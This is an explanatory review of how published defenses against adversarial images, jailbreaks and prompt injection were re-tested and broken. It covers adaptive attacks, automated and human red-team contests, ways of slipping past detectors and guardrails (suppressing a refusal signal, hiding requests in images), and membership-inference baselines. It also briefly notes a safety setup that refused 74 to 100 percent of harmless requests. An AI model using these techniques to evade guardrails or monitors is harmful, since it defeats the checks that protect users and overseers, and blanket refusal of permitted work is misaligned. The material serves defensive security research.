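In each case, either an attacker with more options does no better or a crude method beats a refined one, which suggests that the attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may miss some cases of gradient masking.

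### Why adversarial training held up

Two of the nine defenses didn't rely on gradient masking, and both were forms of adversarial training. The idea is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. In the version by Madry and colleagues, the training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big],$$

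where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $\delta$ is the change to the image's $N$ pixel values, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the worst permitted change to an image. Nobody can compute it exactly, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which makes every training step a small contest between an attack and the model.

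Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims for the defense by Madry and colleagues, and they list its accuracy as 47 percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They believe it causes no gradient masking. Nothing in the defense blocks the gradient, and attacks that follow the gradient find errors on many images. The 47 percent is still only an upper bound, but it comes from an attack that had a usable gradient. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks for gradient masking on their defense.

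The claims that survived were also modest. The paper on the second defense, a variant that needs less computation, claimed only 16 percent accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, while the method of Madry and colleagues kept over 70 percent. The Madry method still gave only limited protection when an attacker's changes were measured another way, and researchers at the time found it difficult to apply to the larger ImageNet photographs.

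Adding a second defense to adversarial training can make it worse. Athalye and colleagues attacked a model that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, and reduced its accuracy under attack from 80 percent to 30 percent, well below that of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to handle the images a stronger attack would find.

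### Thirteen defenses, most of them tested with adaptive attacks

After these results, researchers proposing a defense increasingly tested it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and beat all of them. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition.

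Tramèr and colleagues write that "almost all" of the thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks, but according to their own case studies, at most eleven had. Two papers had no such analysis, and a third had none explicitly. The researchers also selected the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They did fix the selection before they knew the results, and they reported every case.

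Four of the defenses allow a direct comparison of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 0.031 for the others.

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported it | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
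| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble defense combines several networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers. It does not block the gradient that attacks follow. Its designers tested it against many attacks, several of them nearly identical, but stopped the main ones after 10 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. With 50 steps it fell to 20 percent, and with 250 to 10 percent. Running the attack three times from different random starting points brought it to 7 percent. They then switched to a very different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5 percent, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

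Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to make gradients useless to an attacker. The network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the output jump. They assumed that attacks would be weaker without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 small random changes to it, and their attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. The defense had ruined the adversarial training it was combined with.

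The defense based on error-correcting codes applied an exponential function and then a logarithm. These cancel mathematically, but computing them made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing both operations and using a more stable loss brought accuracy below 20 percent, and a few standard refinements lowered it further. Carlini later attacked Sabre in a similar way, by removing one function call.

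Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the model's answers. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that ran an ineffective attack several times and averaged the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9 percent, close to the same model's 42.5 percent without the defense. The designers' own results had already contained a warning sign, since for one model knowing about the defense hardly helped the attacker.

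The speech defense transcribes part of a recording, compares the result with the same part of the full transcript, and rejects the recording if they differ too much. Its designers had tried what Tramèr and colleagues considered almost exactly the right attack. The attack failed some of the time even with no limit on the changes, although an attacker who can replace the whole recording must eventually succeed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in the designers' attack code but could not check because it was unreleased. Their own version succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

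Tramèr and colleagues used existing tools and no new mathematics, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, argues that simpler attacks do better because researchers who use all their ingenuity to attack an undefended model have none left for adapting the attack to a defense. He applies this to his own best-known attack, which ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent with a further search on top, and now thinks plain projected gradient descent was the better choice. Zhang and colleagues still used that method for their 2026 attacks on commercial models, running it on public models and sending the resulting images to the commercial ones.

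### A standard attack and its blind spot

Many of these mistakes are routine, such as running an attack for too few steps, choosing a poor step size or relying on several versions of the same attack. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which combines different kinds of attack and leaves no settings for the researcher to choose. RobustBench, a public ranking of image defenses that began the same year, uses it to test entries the same way. This makes it much harder for designers to get a high score by attacking their own defense badly, but the score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

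Defenses that use dummy classes show how far off a defense's reported robustness can be. They give each of the $K$ real classes a dummy twin, so the model has $2K$ possible outputs. The designers train the model to label ordinary cat images "cat" and altered ones "dummy cat". In use, the system treats both labels as "cat".

Let $z_i$ be the model's score for class $i$, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $y+K$ be its dummy twin. A standard attack tries to make some other score higher than $z_y$. The easiest way is usually to raise the dummy's score, since the training encouraged exactly that, but the final answer is then still correct. To cause a real error, the attacker needs

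$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote an attack for this condition. It pushes down both scores at once, with a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

on the real class and $1 - w$ on its twin, so that more effort goes into whichever is ahead. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the effort shifts. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, one of these defenses had 58.61 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which took 4,900 steps. The new attack reduced it to 32.01 percent in 100 steps and 29.52 percent in 1,000. (Yu and colleagues give slightly different values in a figure, but the drop is about 30 points there as well.)

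The stronger form of the new attack also reversed AutoAttack's ranking of the defenses. Yu and colleagues tested three versions that differed in their underlying adversarial training. The versions scored 58.61, 57.18 and 50.18 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 29.52, 31.32 and 39.83 percent, respectively, under the new attack.

The 2017 attack on the eleventh class had worked on the same principle, because it treated the extra class as something to avoid. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that people write standard attacks with existing defenses in mind, so a new kind of defense may not fit the attacks' assumptions. Tramèr and colleagues had already concluded that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

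### Can a language model do the work?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could take over the work of attacking published image defenses. They began with almost all of the roughly 612,000 papers posted to a large preprint archive in the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 papers that might propose defenses against altered images. The researchers then chose 211 that certainly proposed such defenses, had public code and differed enough from one another.

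Carlini and colleagues could get only 46 of the 211 defenses to run, after spending up to a few hours on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong, and more effort might have got more of the code running. But an outsider with only a few hours would have been unable to test nearly four out of five of these defenses, even though the code was public.

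The 46 papers gave 51 working implementations, because some proposed several defenses and others existed in more than one version. The researchers added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which cont
ains published defenses rewritten as simply as possible for students. A language model received the code and 1,000 images and had to produce altered images within the budget. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, because a model with 90 percent accuracy on unaltered images and a true robust accuracy of 50 percent could never count as broken.

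An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75 percent) but only 13 percent of the 51 real defenses. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke fewer exercises, 13 of 24, but more real defenses, 11 of 51. (Carlini and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count on the real defenses as 6 in one place and 9 in another, but both are below 11.) Testing on the exercises alone would have overstated both models' ability to break real defenses and ranked them in the wrong order.

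The researchers divided each attack into four tasks to see where the agents got stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses to accept an image and return an answer in the required form. It could compute a gradient for 22 of these, take a single useful step for 13, and complete a full attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have. Gradient masking also stopped them. When the gradient existed but didn't point in a useful direction, the agent never found the right fix.

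Carlini and colleagues warn that an agent's success on their benchmark doesn't prove the original defense fails, since they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it. An agent's failure proves even less, because most of the defenses the agents failed to break may be just as weak as the ones they broke. Trying an agent is still cheap, at about 50 cents to four dollars per defense. The scores come from models available in early 2025, and later models may do much better.

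## Language model defenses tested by algorithms and by people

Programs that use gradients are far better than people at attacking image classifiers. Text is harder to attack this way because one word can't turn gradually into another, and people are often better than programs at finding wording that gets past a language model. Nasr and colleagues used both programs and people when they re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in 2025. They beat all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90 percent, although most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

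### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues picked twelve defenses that use a wide range of techniques and sorted them into four families. Several of the defenses protect agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a calendar.

- Added text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. RPO adds a passage that a program has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
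- Training on attacks. Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks), StruQ and MetaSecAlign (both against prompt injection) retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Detectors. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that inspect text on its way into or out of the model and block what looks like an attack.
- Secrets. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data. If the model fails, the data probably contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarize in place of the user's request. A tool call that occurs in both runs probably came from the data, since the user's request was absent from the second.

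### Four kinds of attacker

Each attack repeats the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones.

The gradient attack works as it does on images, by following slopes. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attack, receives the response and its score, and tries again, five times per session. After 32 sessions on each target, training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The researchers also gave this model the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

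The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best of them, eight at a time. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure alone wouldn't show which failed attempts came close. The attack can send up to 800 queries per task.

The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but the organisers didn't tell them that a defense might be present.

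### Reported and re-tested rates

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks for agents, had a reported success rate of 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. The search attack raised it to 96 percent. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ and in 98 percent of tests against RPO, compared with 96 percent for the gradient attack on RPO. Reinforcement learning also evaded Data Sentinel every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

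For the other defenses, Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 AgentDojo tasks with several underlying models. The success rates below are shares of tasks, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
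| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

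Attacks can succeed more often when they use knowledge of the defense, as the tests of MELON show. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76 percent of tasks without any information about MELON, because it sometimes found, by chance, text that triggered the harmful action only in the first run. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it targeted such text and succeeded on 95 percent.

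### Why the first tests gave such low rates

Researchers usually test these defenses with a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on some earlier model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search succeeded on 75 percent of tasks. A researcher could therefore have added a useless defense to GPT-5 Mini, run the fixed attack, and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

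Static tests especially overstate the strength of defenses trained on known attacks. If the test attacks resemble the training attacks, they may fail only because the model or detector has learned to recognise them. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those attacks. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notices, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of genuine mail.

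Some designers tested their defenses with an optimising attack, but usually a generic one run with little computation. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request and swaps them one at a time to make the model more likely to comply. A standard run tunes about 20 tokens over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Designers may be tempted to stop such a long run early. GCG's usual objective also doesn't account for any defense.

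An evaluation that stops too early can miss a weakness completely. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the first attempts all scored badly. Partway through training, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked and then improved them quickly. A shorter search was enough against MetaSecAlign. On the tasks where the search succeeded, it took a median of 37 queries to find a working attack, about 23 more than the median of 14 for the Llama model on which MetaSecAlign is built.

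### How far these results reach

The twelve success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tasks, models and attacks differ. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test where they could, and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. Even in the table above, where the tasks are the same, the underlying model matters as much as the defense. GPT-5 Mini with no defense did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard.

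The researchers conclude that added text protects a model no better than having no defense. That fits their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. They expect a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested. They ran the search only once per task, and its results vary a lot from run to run, so some of the difference may be chance.

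Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more help than many real attackers would have. When attacking a detector, the search algorithm received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who sends a single malicious email to a stranger's assistant gets no score and may not get a second try. The researchers grant that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one part of a larger defense. Their results refute the claim that these defenses stop a determined attacker, but don't measure how much harm the defenses prevent in ordinary use.

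### People against the search

The contestants and the search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one contestant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them.

This comparison favours the people, because it compares one run of the search with the best result from up to several hundred contestants. Only three individuals attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows that a large group finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search.

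The contestants succeeded on a far smaller share of attempts than of targets. On the MELON task, between 0 and 2.4 percent of attempts worked, depending on the model. Success rates by attempt depend on who is trying and how carefully. On the PromptGuard task, 23.8 percent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the detector and 9.3 percent without it. A detector that only blocks text can hardly make an agent easier to fool, so the difference probably comes from the contestants.

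### An adaptive attack that missed

Knowing how a defense works doesn't guarantee a good attack on it. JBShield looks at a language model's internal values as it processes a prompt and computes two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both are above their thresholds:

$$s_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{harm}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{jailbreak}} > t_{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

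JBShield's designers tested it on Llama 3 8B against a version of GCG that manipulated both its harm score and its jailbreak score, and they reported an attack success rate of zero. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) point out that an attacker needs to get only one score below its threshold. Their attack lowers the harm score and leaves the jailbreak score alone. It also weakens the internal signal that normally leads the model to refuse, because a prompt that gets past the detector is useless to the attacker if the model then declines to answer.

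This attack succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average over five configurations of the detector, and 53.4 percent in the best case. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to counteract a jailbreak after detecting it, the rate reached 30.7 percent. Derya and Sunar developed the attack only after weaker versions had failed. Carlini and Wagner similarly needed a second attempt on one of the ten image detectors they attacked.

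### Who refused?

A defended chatbot can turn down a harmful request in two ways. The guardrail, a separate filter like the detectors above, may block it, or the model may refuse because of its training. Most papers report the total number of requests turned down and attribute all of them to the guardrail.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so researchers can count the blocks by searching their saved responses for that exact message. If $B$ is the number of blocks and $M$ the number of refusals by the model, the guardrail's share is

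$$\frac{B}{B + M}.$$

Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to two models that accept both text and images and were protected by the WildGuard guardrail. They disguised the requests, for instance as programming exercises, and used 100 prompts for each combination of model and disguise. Of each 100, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41 to 45 percent of the requests stopped.

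When the researchers put the request into an image, the share WildGuard blocked fell to zero, because WildGuard reads only text. In a separate test with a third model, it blocked all 100 plainly written requests as text but none of them as images, even though the requests were undisguised. It also let every harmless image through, because it never received any of the images. On one model, a text-only guardrail produced none of the 91 refusals recorded in 100 attempts, while a guardrail that can also read images produced 99 of 100. Judged only by total refusals, 91 and 100, the two guardrails appeared almost equally safe.

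When the evaluators gave WildGuard the original request instead of the disguised version, the share rose to 99 percent and attack success fell from between 25 and 48 percent to 1 percent. A guardrail in use would not have the original request, because the attacker sends only the disguised text. Testers can easily supply it by mistake, though, since the files often store both versions side by side. Zhang and colleagues found this risk in several published test programs, but the only inflated result they identified came from their own measurements of another defense, ECSO. Its largest benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to 3 when they gave it only what the attacker sent.

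The share of requests a guardrail blocks doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused those requests anyway. A guardrail that blocks fewer requests can prevent more harm if the model would have answered them. To measure the effect, researchers have to run the same attacks with and without the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised text. That is a real benefit in most of their tests, but it would have looked three to six times as large if WildGuard had read the original request instead.

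A system can reach a near-zero attack success rate by refusing almost everything. In one comparison on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score also refused 74 to 100 percent of harmless requests.

### Thousands of copies of one trick

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the model on them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bigger collection is better, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

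He and colleagues retrained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and attacked both copies in three new ways on 40 other tasks. The most successful attack on each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5 percent of tasks and the other on 27.5 percent. The larger collection also gave the weaker defense in two of three further comparisons, which used a different model, a different training method or both.

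The sample is too small to support a strong conclusion from this difference. The two rates are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. If the two groups of 40 were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so a gap of 20 points could be chance. In the other three comparisons, the gap was only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks also weren't typical, because the researchers picked ones where simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

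An attack tool gets a reward for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse that trick across tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's designers had noticed that the tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of attacks that use the same trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

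To measure how varied the techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection worked. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques and had another model rate how well the list explained attacks that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had produced. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

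Their own tool, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new techniques. If $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and $E$ is how well the existing list explains the attack, the extra reward is

$$s\,(1 - E).$$

A reworded copy of an old trick has an $E$ near 1 and gets almost no credit, while a failed attack gets none, however original it is. PIPETTE's collection reached a score of about 0.6 on the outside attacks, and training on it gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four comparisons. But this collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so size itself does no harm, and the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of variety from that of more examples. He and colleagues haven't checked the rating model against human judgment, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

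Customers learn little about how thorough a company's own tests were from a report of thousands of successful attacks. The number of distinct techniques would be more informative if people could agree on how to count them.

### Contests with prizes

Public contests bring in people who didn't build the system and have a reason to break it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large contest focused on agents that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, also large and focused on agents. Both took place on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies.

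| | 2025 agent contest | Later prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Targets | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 contest, people found successful attacks against every model and for every kind of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7 percent. Overall, attacks succeeded in 12.7 percent of sessions but only about 3.4 percent of the 1.8 million attempts, so a reader comparing contests has to check which rate each one reports.

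The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. When given 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the contest, so the attacks didn't depend on quirks of the models they were developed on.

The later contest set a harder goal, since in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn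 attacks. That claim is too strong, because more skilled contestants might have done better with the same access. The rates are better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how often they happen.

Prizes influence which attacks people look for. The 2025 contest paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model, which rewarded contestants for finding an attack that worked and repeating it. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for every token in an attack and paid $200 for the shortest successful one on each task, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep looking for a different attack. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, people could switch freely between models, and a few skilled contestants found a large share of the attacks. To compare the models more fairly, the organisers hid their names and showed them to each contestant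 in a different random order. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

If a company offers a prize for breaking its system and nobody claims it, the result is similar to a run of failed trials. It shows that the people who tried didn't succeed with the time and access they had. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried, how long they spent, whether they knew how the defense worked and whether the prize was enough to pay for a week of a skilled person's time. The 2025 prize fund comes to about $180 per pairing of model and scenario. Someone who could use the same attack to steal from bank accounts would have a much stronger incentive to keep trying.

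A small contest can also end without a winner by chance. If each attack succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, the rate against Claude Opus 4.5, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 61 percent of the time. In the later contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so contestants hadn't run out of attacks to find.

A prize may go unclaimed because the system is hard to attack, even if the defense being tested contributes nothing. In the contest by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 in one travel task had a success rate of 0.0 percent, to one decimal place, both with and without the Protect AI detector. The model was resisting the attacks by itself, but someone who saw only the result with the detector might credit the detector. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defense in the system, which makes the testers' failure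 more informative.

### Defenses that have held so far

Derya and Sunar proposed a replacement for JBShield. It measures the model's internal refusal signal at several layers and positions in the text, which gives a list of 15 numbers for each prompt, and it flags prompts whose numbers are unusual. If $x$ is the list for a new prompt, $\mu$ the average list for normal prompts and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that describes how those lists vary, the defense computes the Mahalanobis distance

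$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

This distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. An attacker has to weaken the refusal signal enough for the model to comply while keeping all 15 numbers ordinary, and these two aims conflict. Derya and Sunar's best attack with full knowledge of the defense succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. But they designed both the defense and the attack, and they cite earlier work in which other researchers got past detectors that apply the same distance to a model's raw internal values.

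PIPETTE's complete training method also did well. On GPT-OSS-20B, an attack that rewrote its injections up to 248 times per task hijacked the agent on 92.5 percent of the 40 tasks before the training and 10 percent after it. He and colleagues distinguish between attacks that learn from repeated attempts and attacks that exploit knowledge of how the defense works. Their attack did only the first. Knowledge of the defense can matter a good deal, since it raised the success rate of attacks on MELON from 76 to 95 percent.

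Their attacker was also weak. It used a model with 4 billion parameters to write the injections, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for a similar search. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker hijacked the undefended agent on only 17.5 percent of tasks and an agent with MetaSecAlign on 12.5 percent. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent against a larger version of MetaSecAlign. Llama 3.1 8B may not be capable enough to carry out some of the attacker's tasks, but either way a low rate on it is little evidence of how well PIPETTE works.

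Other defenses don't depend on the model recognising an attack. CaMeL splits the agent into two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, which fixes the tools the agent will use. The second reads the emails and web pages but can't use tools. An instruction hidden in an email can mislead the second model, but it can't add a step to the plan the first has already written.

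Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search experiment because the attack was certain to fail on most of the tasks they had selected. That certainty is a stronger reason for confidence than a low attack success rate, since it follows from the design and holds for wording nobody has tried yet, but it covers only tasks where the agent can settle its plan in advance. In tests by He and colleagues of CaMeL on two small models, each fixed attack still got the agent to carry out the attacker's task in 4 to 12 of 420 cases. With Qwen3-4B, CaMeL also lowered the share of user tasks completed, from 62 to 58 percent without an attack and from 44 to 37 percent under attack.

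Rules outside the model may also work when applied to its output. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Deep and colleagues (2026), who ran an adaptive attacker against nine setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter that checked the output against fixed rules did not.

Such restrictions are easiest to apply when the user's request already determines what the agent must do. An agent asked to find a meeting time and send an invitation can plan both steps before it opens any email. If the user asks it to do whatever a colleague's message requests, the plan has to come from the message, and the agent again has to decide which instructions to trust.

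## Privacy, poisoning and jailbreak results tested against fair baselines

Researchers can overstate an attack as easily as a defense. A privacy attack may seem to extract information from a model when the attacker could have guessed it without the model, and researchers may count a jailbreak as a success even when the answer is useless. To catch such errors, a reader needs a baseline, the score someone would get without the attack or without access to the model.

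### Why average accuracy misleads

In the usual test of membership inference, a researcher trains a model on half of a dataset, and an attacker tries to distinguish the records in that half (members) from the rest (non-members). Many papers report the share of correct guesses, which would be about 50 percent for random guessing. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object that an attack can have high average accuracy without reliably identifying any member.

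"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. Suppose there are 100,000 people, half of them in the training data. Attack A is always right about 100 particular people and guesses at random about the rest, so it makes about 100 + 49,950 = 50,050 correct guesses. Attack B has a 50.05 percent chance of being right about each person, which gives the same total. Attack B is useless because each guess is barely better than a coin toss, but someone with attack A can name about 50 people who were certainly in the data. If the data came from a clinic, those 50 people have lost their privacy.

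One of the simplest real attacks guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low, because training reduces the loss on the records it uses. The attack was right 60 percent of the time overall against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should be most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time. Among the 1 percent with the highest loss it was always right, so it was good at recognising images that were not in the training data.

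Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the share of members an attack finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag at most 0.1 percent of non-members. The simple attack finds no members at that threshold.

Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), allows for some records being easier than others. A model may be confident about a typical photograph of a cat whether or not it trained on it. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with the record in question and some without it. For each one the attacker computes the score $s = \log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer, and fits one normal curve to the scores of the models that saw the record and another to the rest. The attacker then computes the target model's score on the record and the ratio

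$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A high ratio means the score is much more typical of models that trained on the record than of models that didn't. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

### Guessing without the model

The test is fair only if chance alone decides which records are members. Researchers can ensure this when they train the model themselves. But many developers of large models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to assemble the two groups afterwards, often by taking older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used "blind" methods, which never query a model, to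 check eight datasets built after the fact.

WikiMIA, for example, consists of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 (members) and from 2023 onwards (non-members). One blind method extracted every date in a text and labeled the text a member if the latest date was before 2023. It found 52.3 percent of members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of non-members. The best published attack, which used a model, found 43.2 percent at the same false positive rate. A classifier based only on which words a text contained found 94.7 percent.

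| Members and non-members | False positive rate | Members found, best published attack | Members found, blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and from 2023 on | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific preprints from before March 2023, and from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints from February 2023, and from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Images with English captions, and with captions translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

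Even a one-month gap left detectable differences between preprints. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that March, or a tag used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline. The caption dataset was carefully designed to make members and non-members alike, using captions that were hard to tell apart on average. Unusual captions still revealed membership. For example, a few characters, including two Russian letters, were much more common among members.

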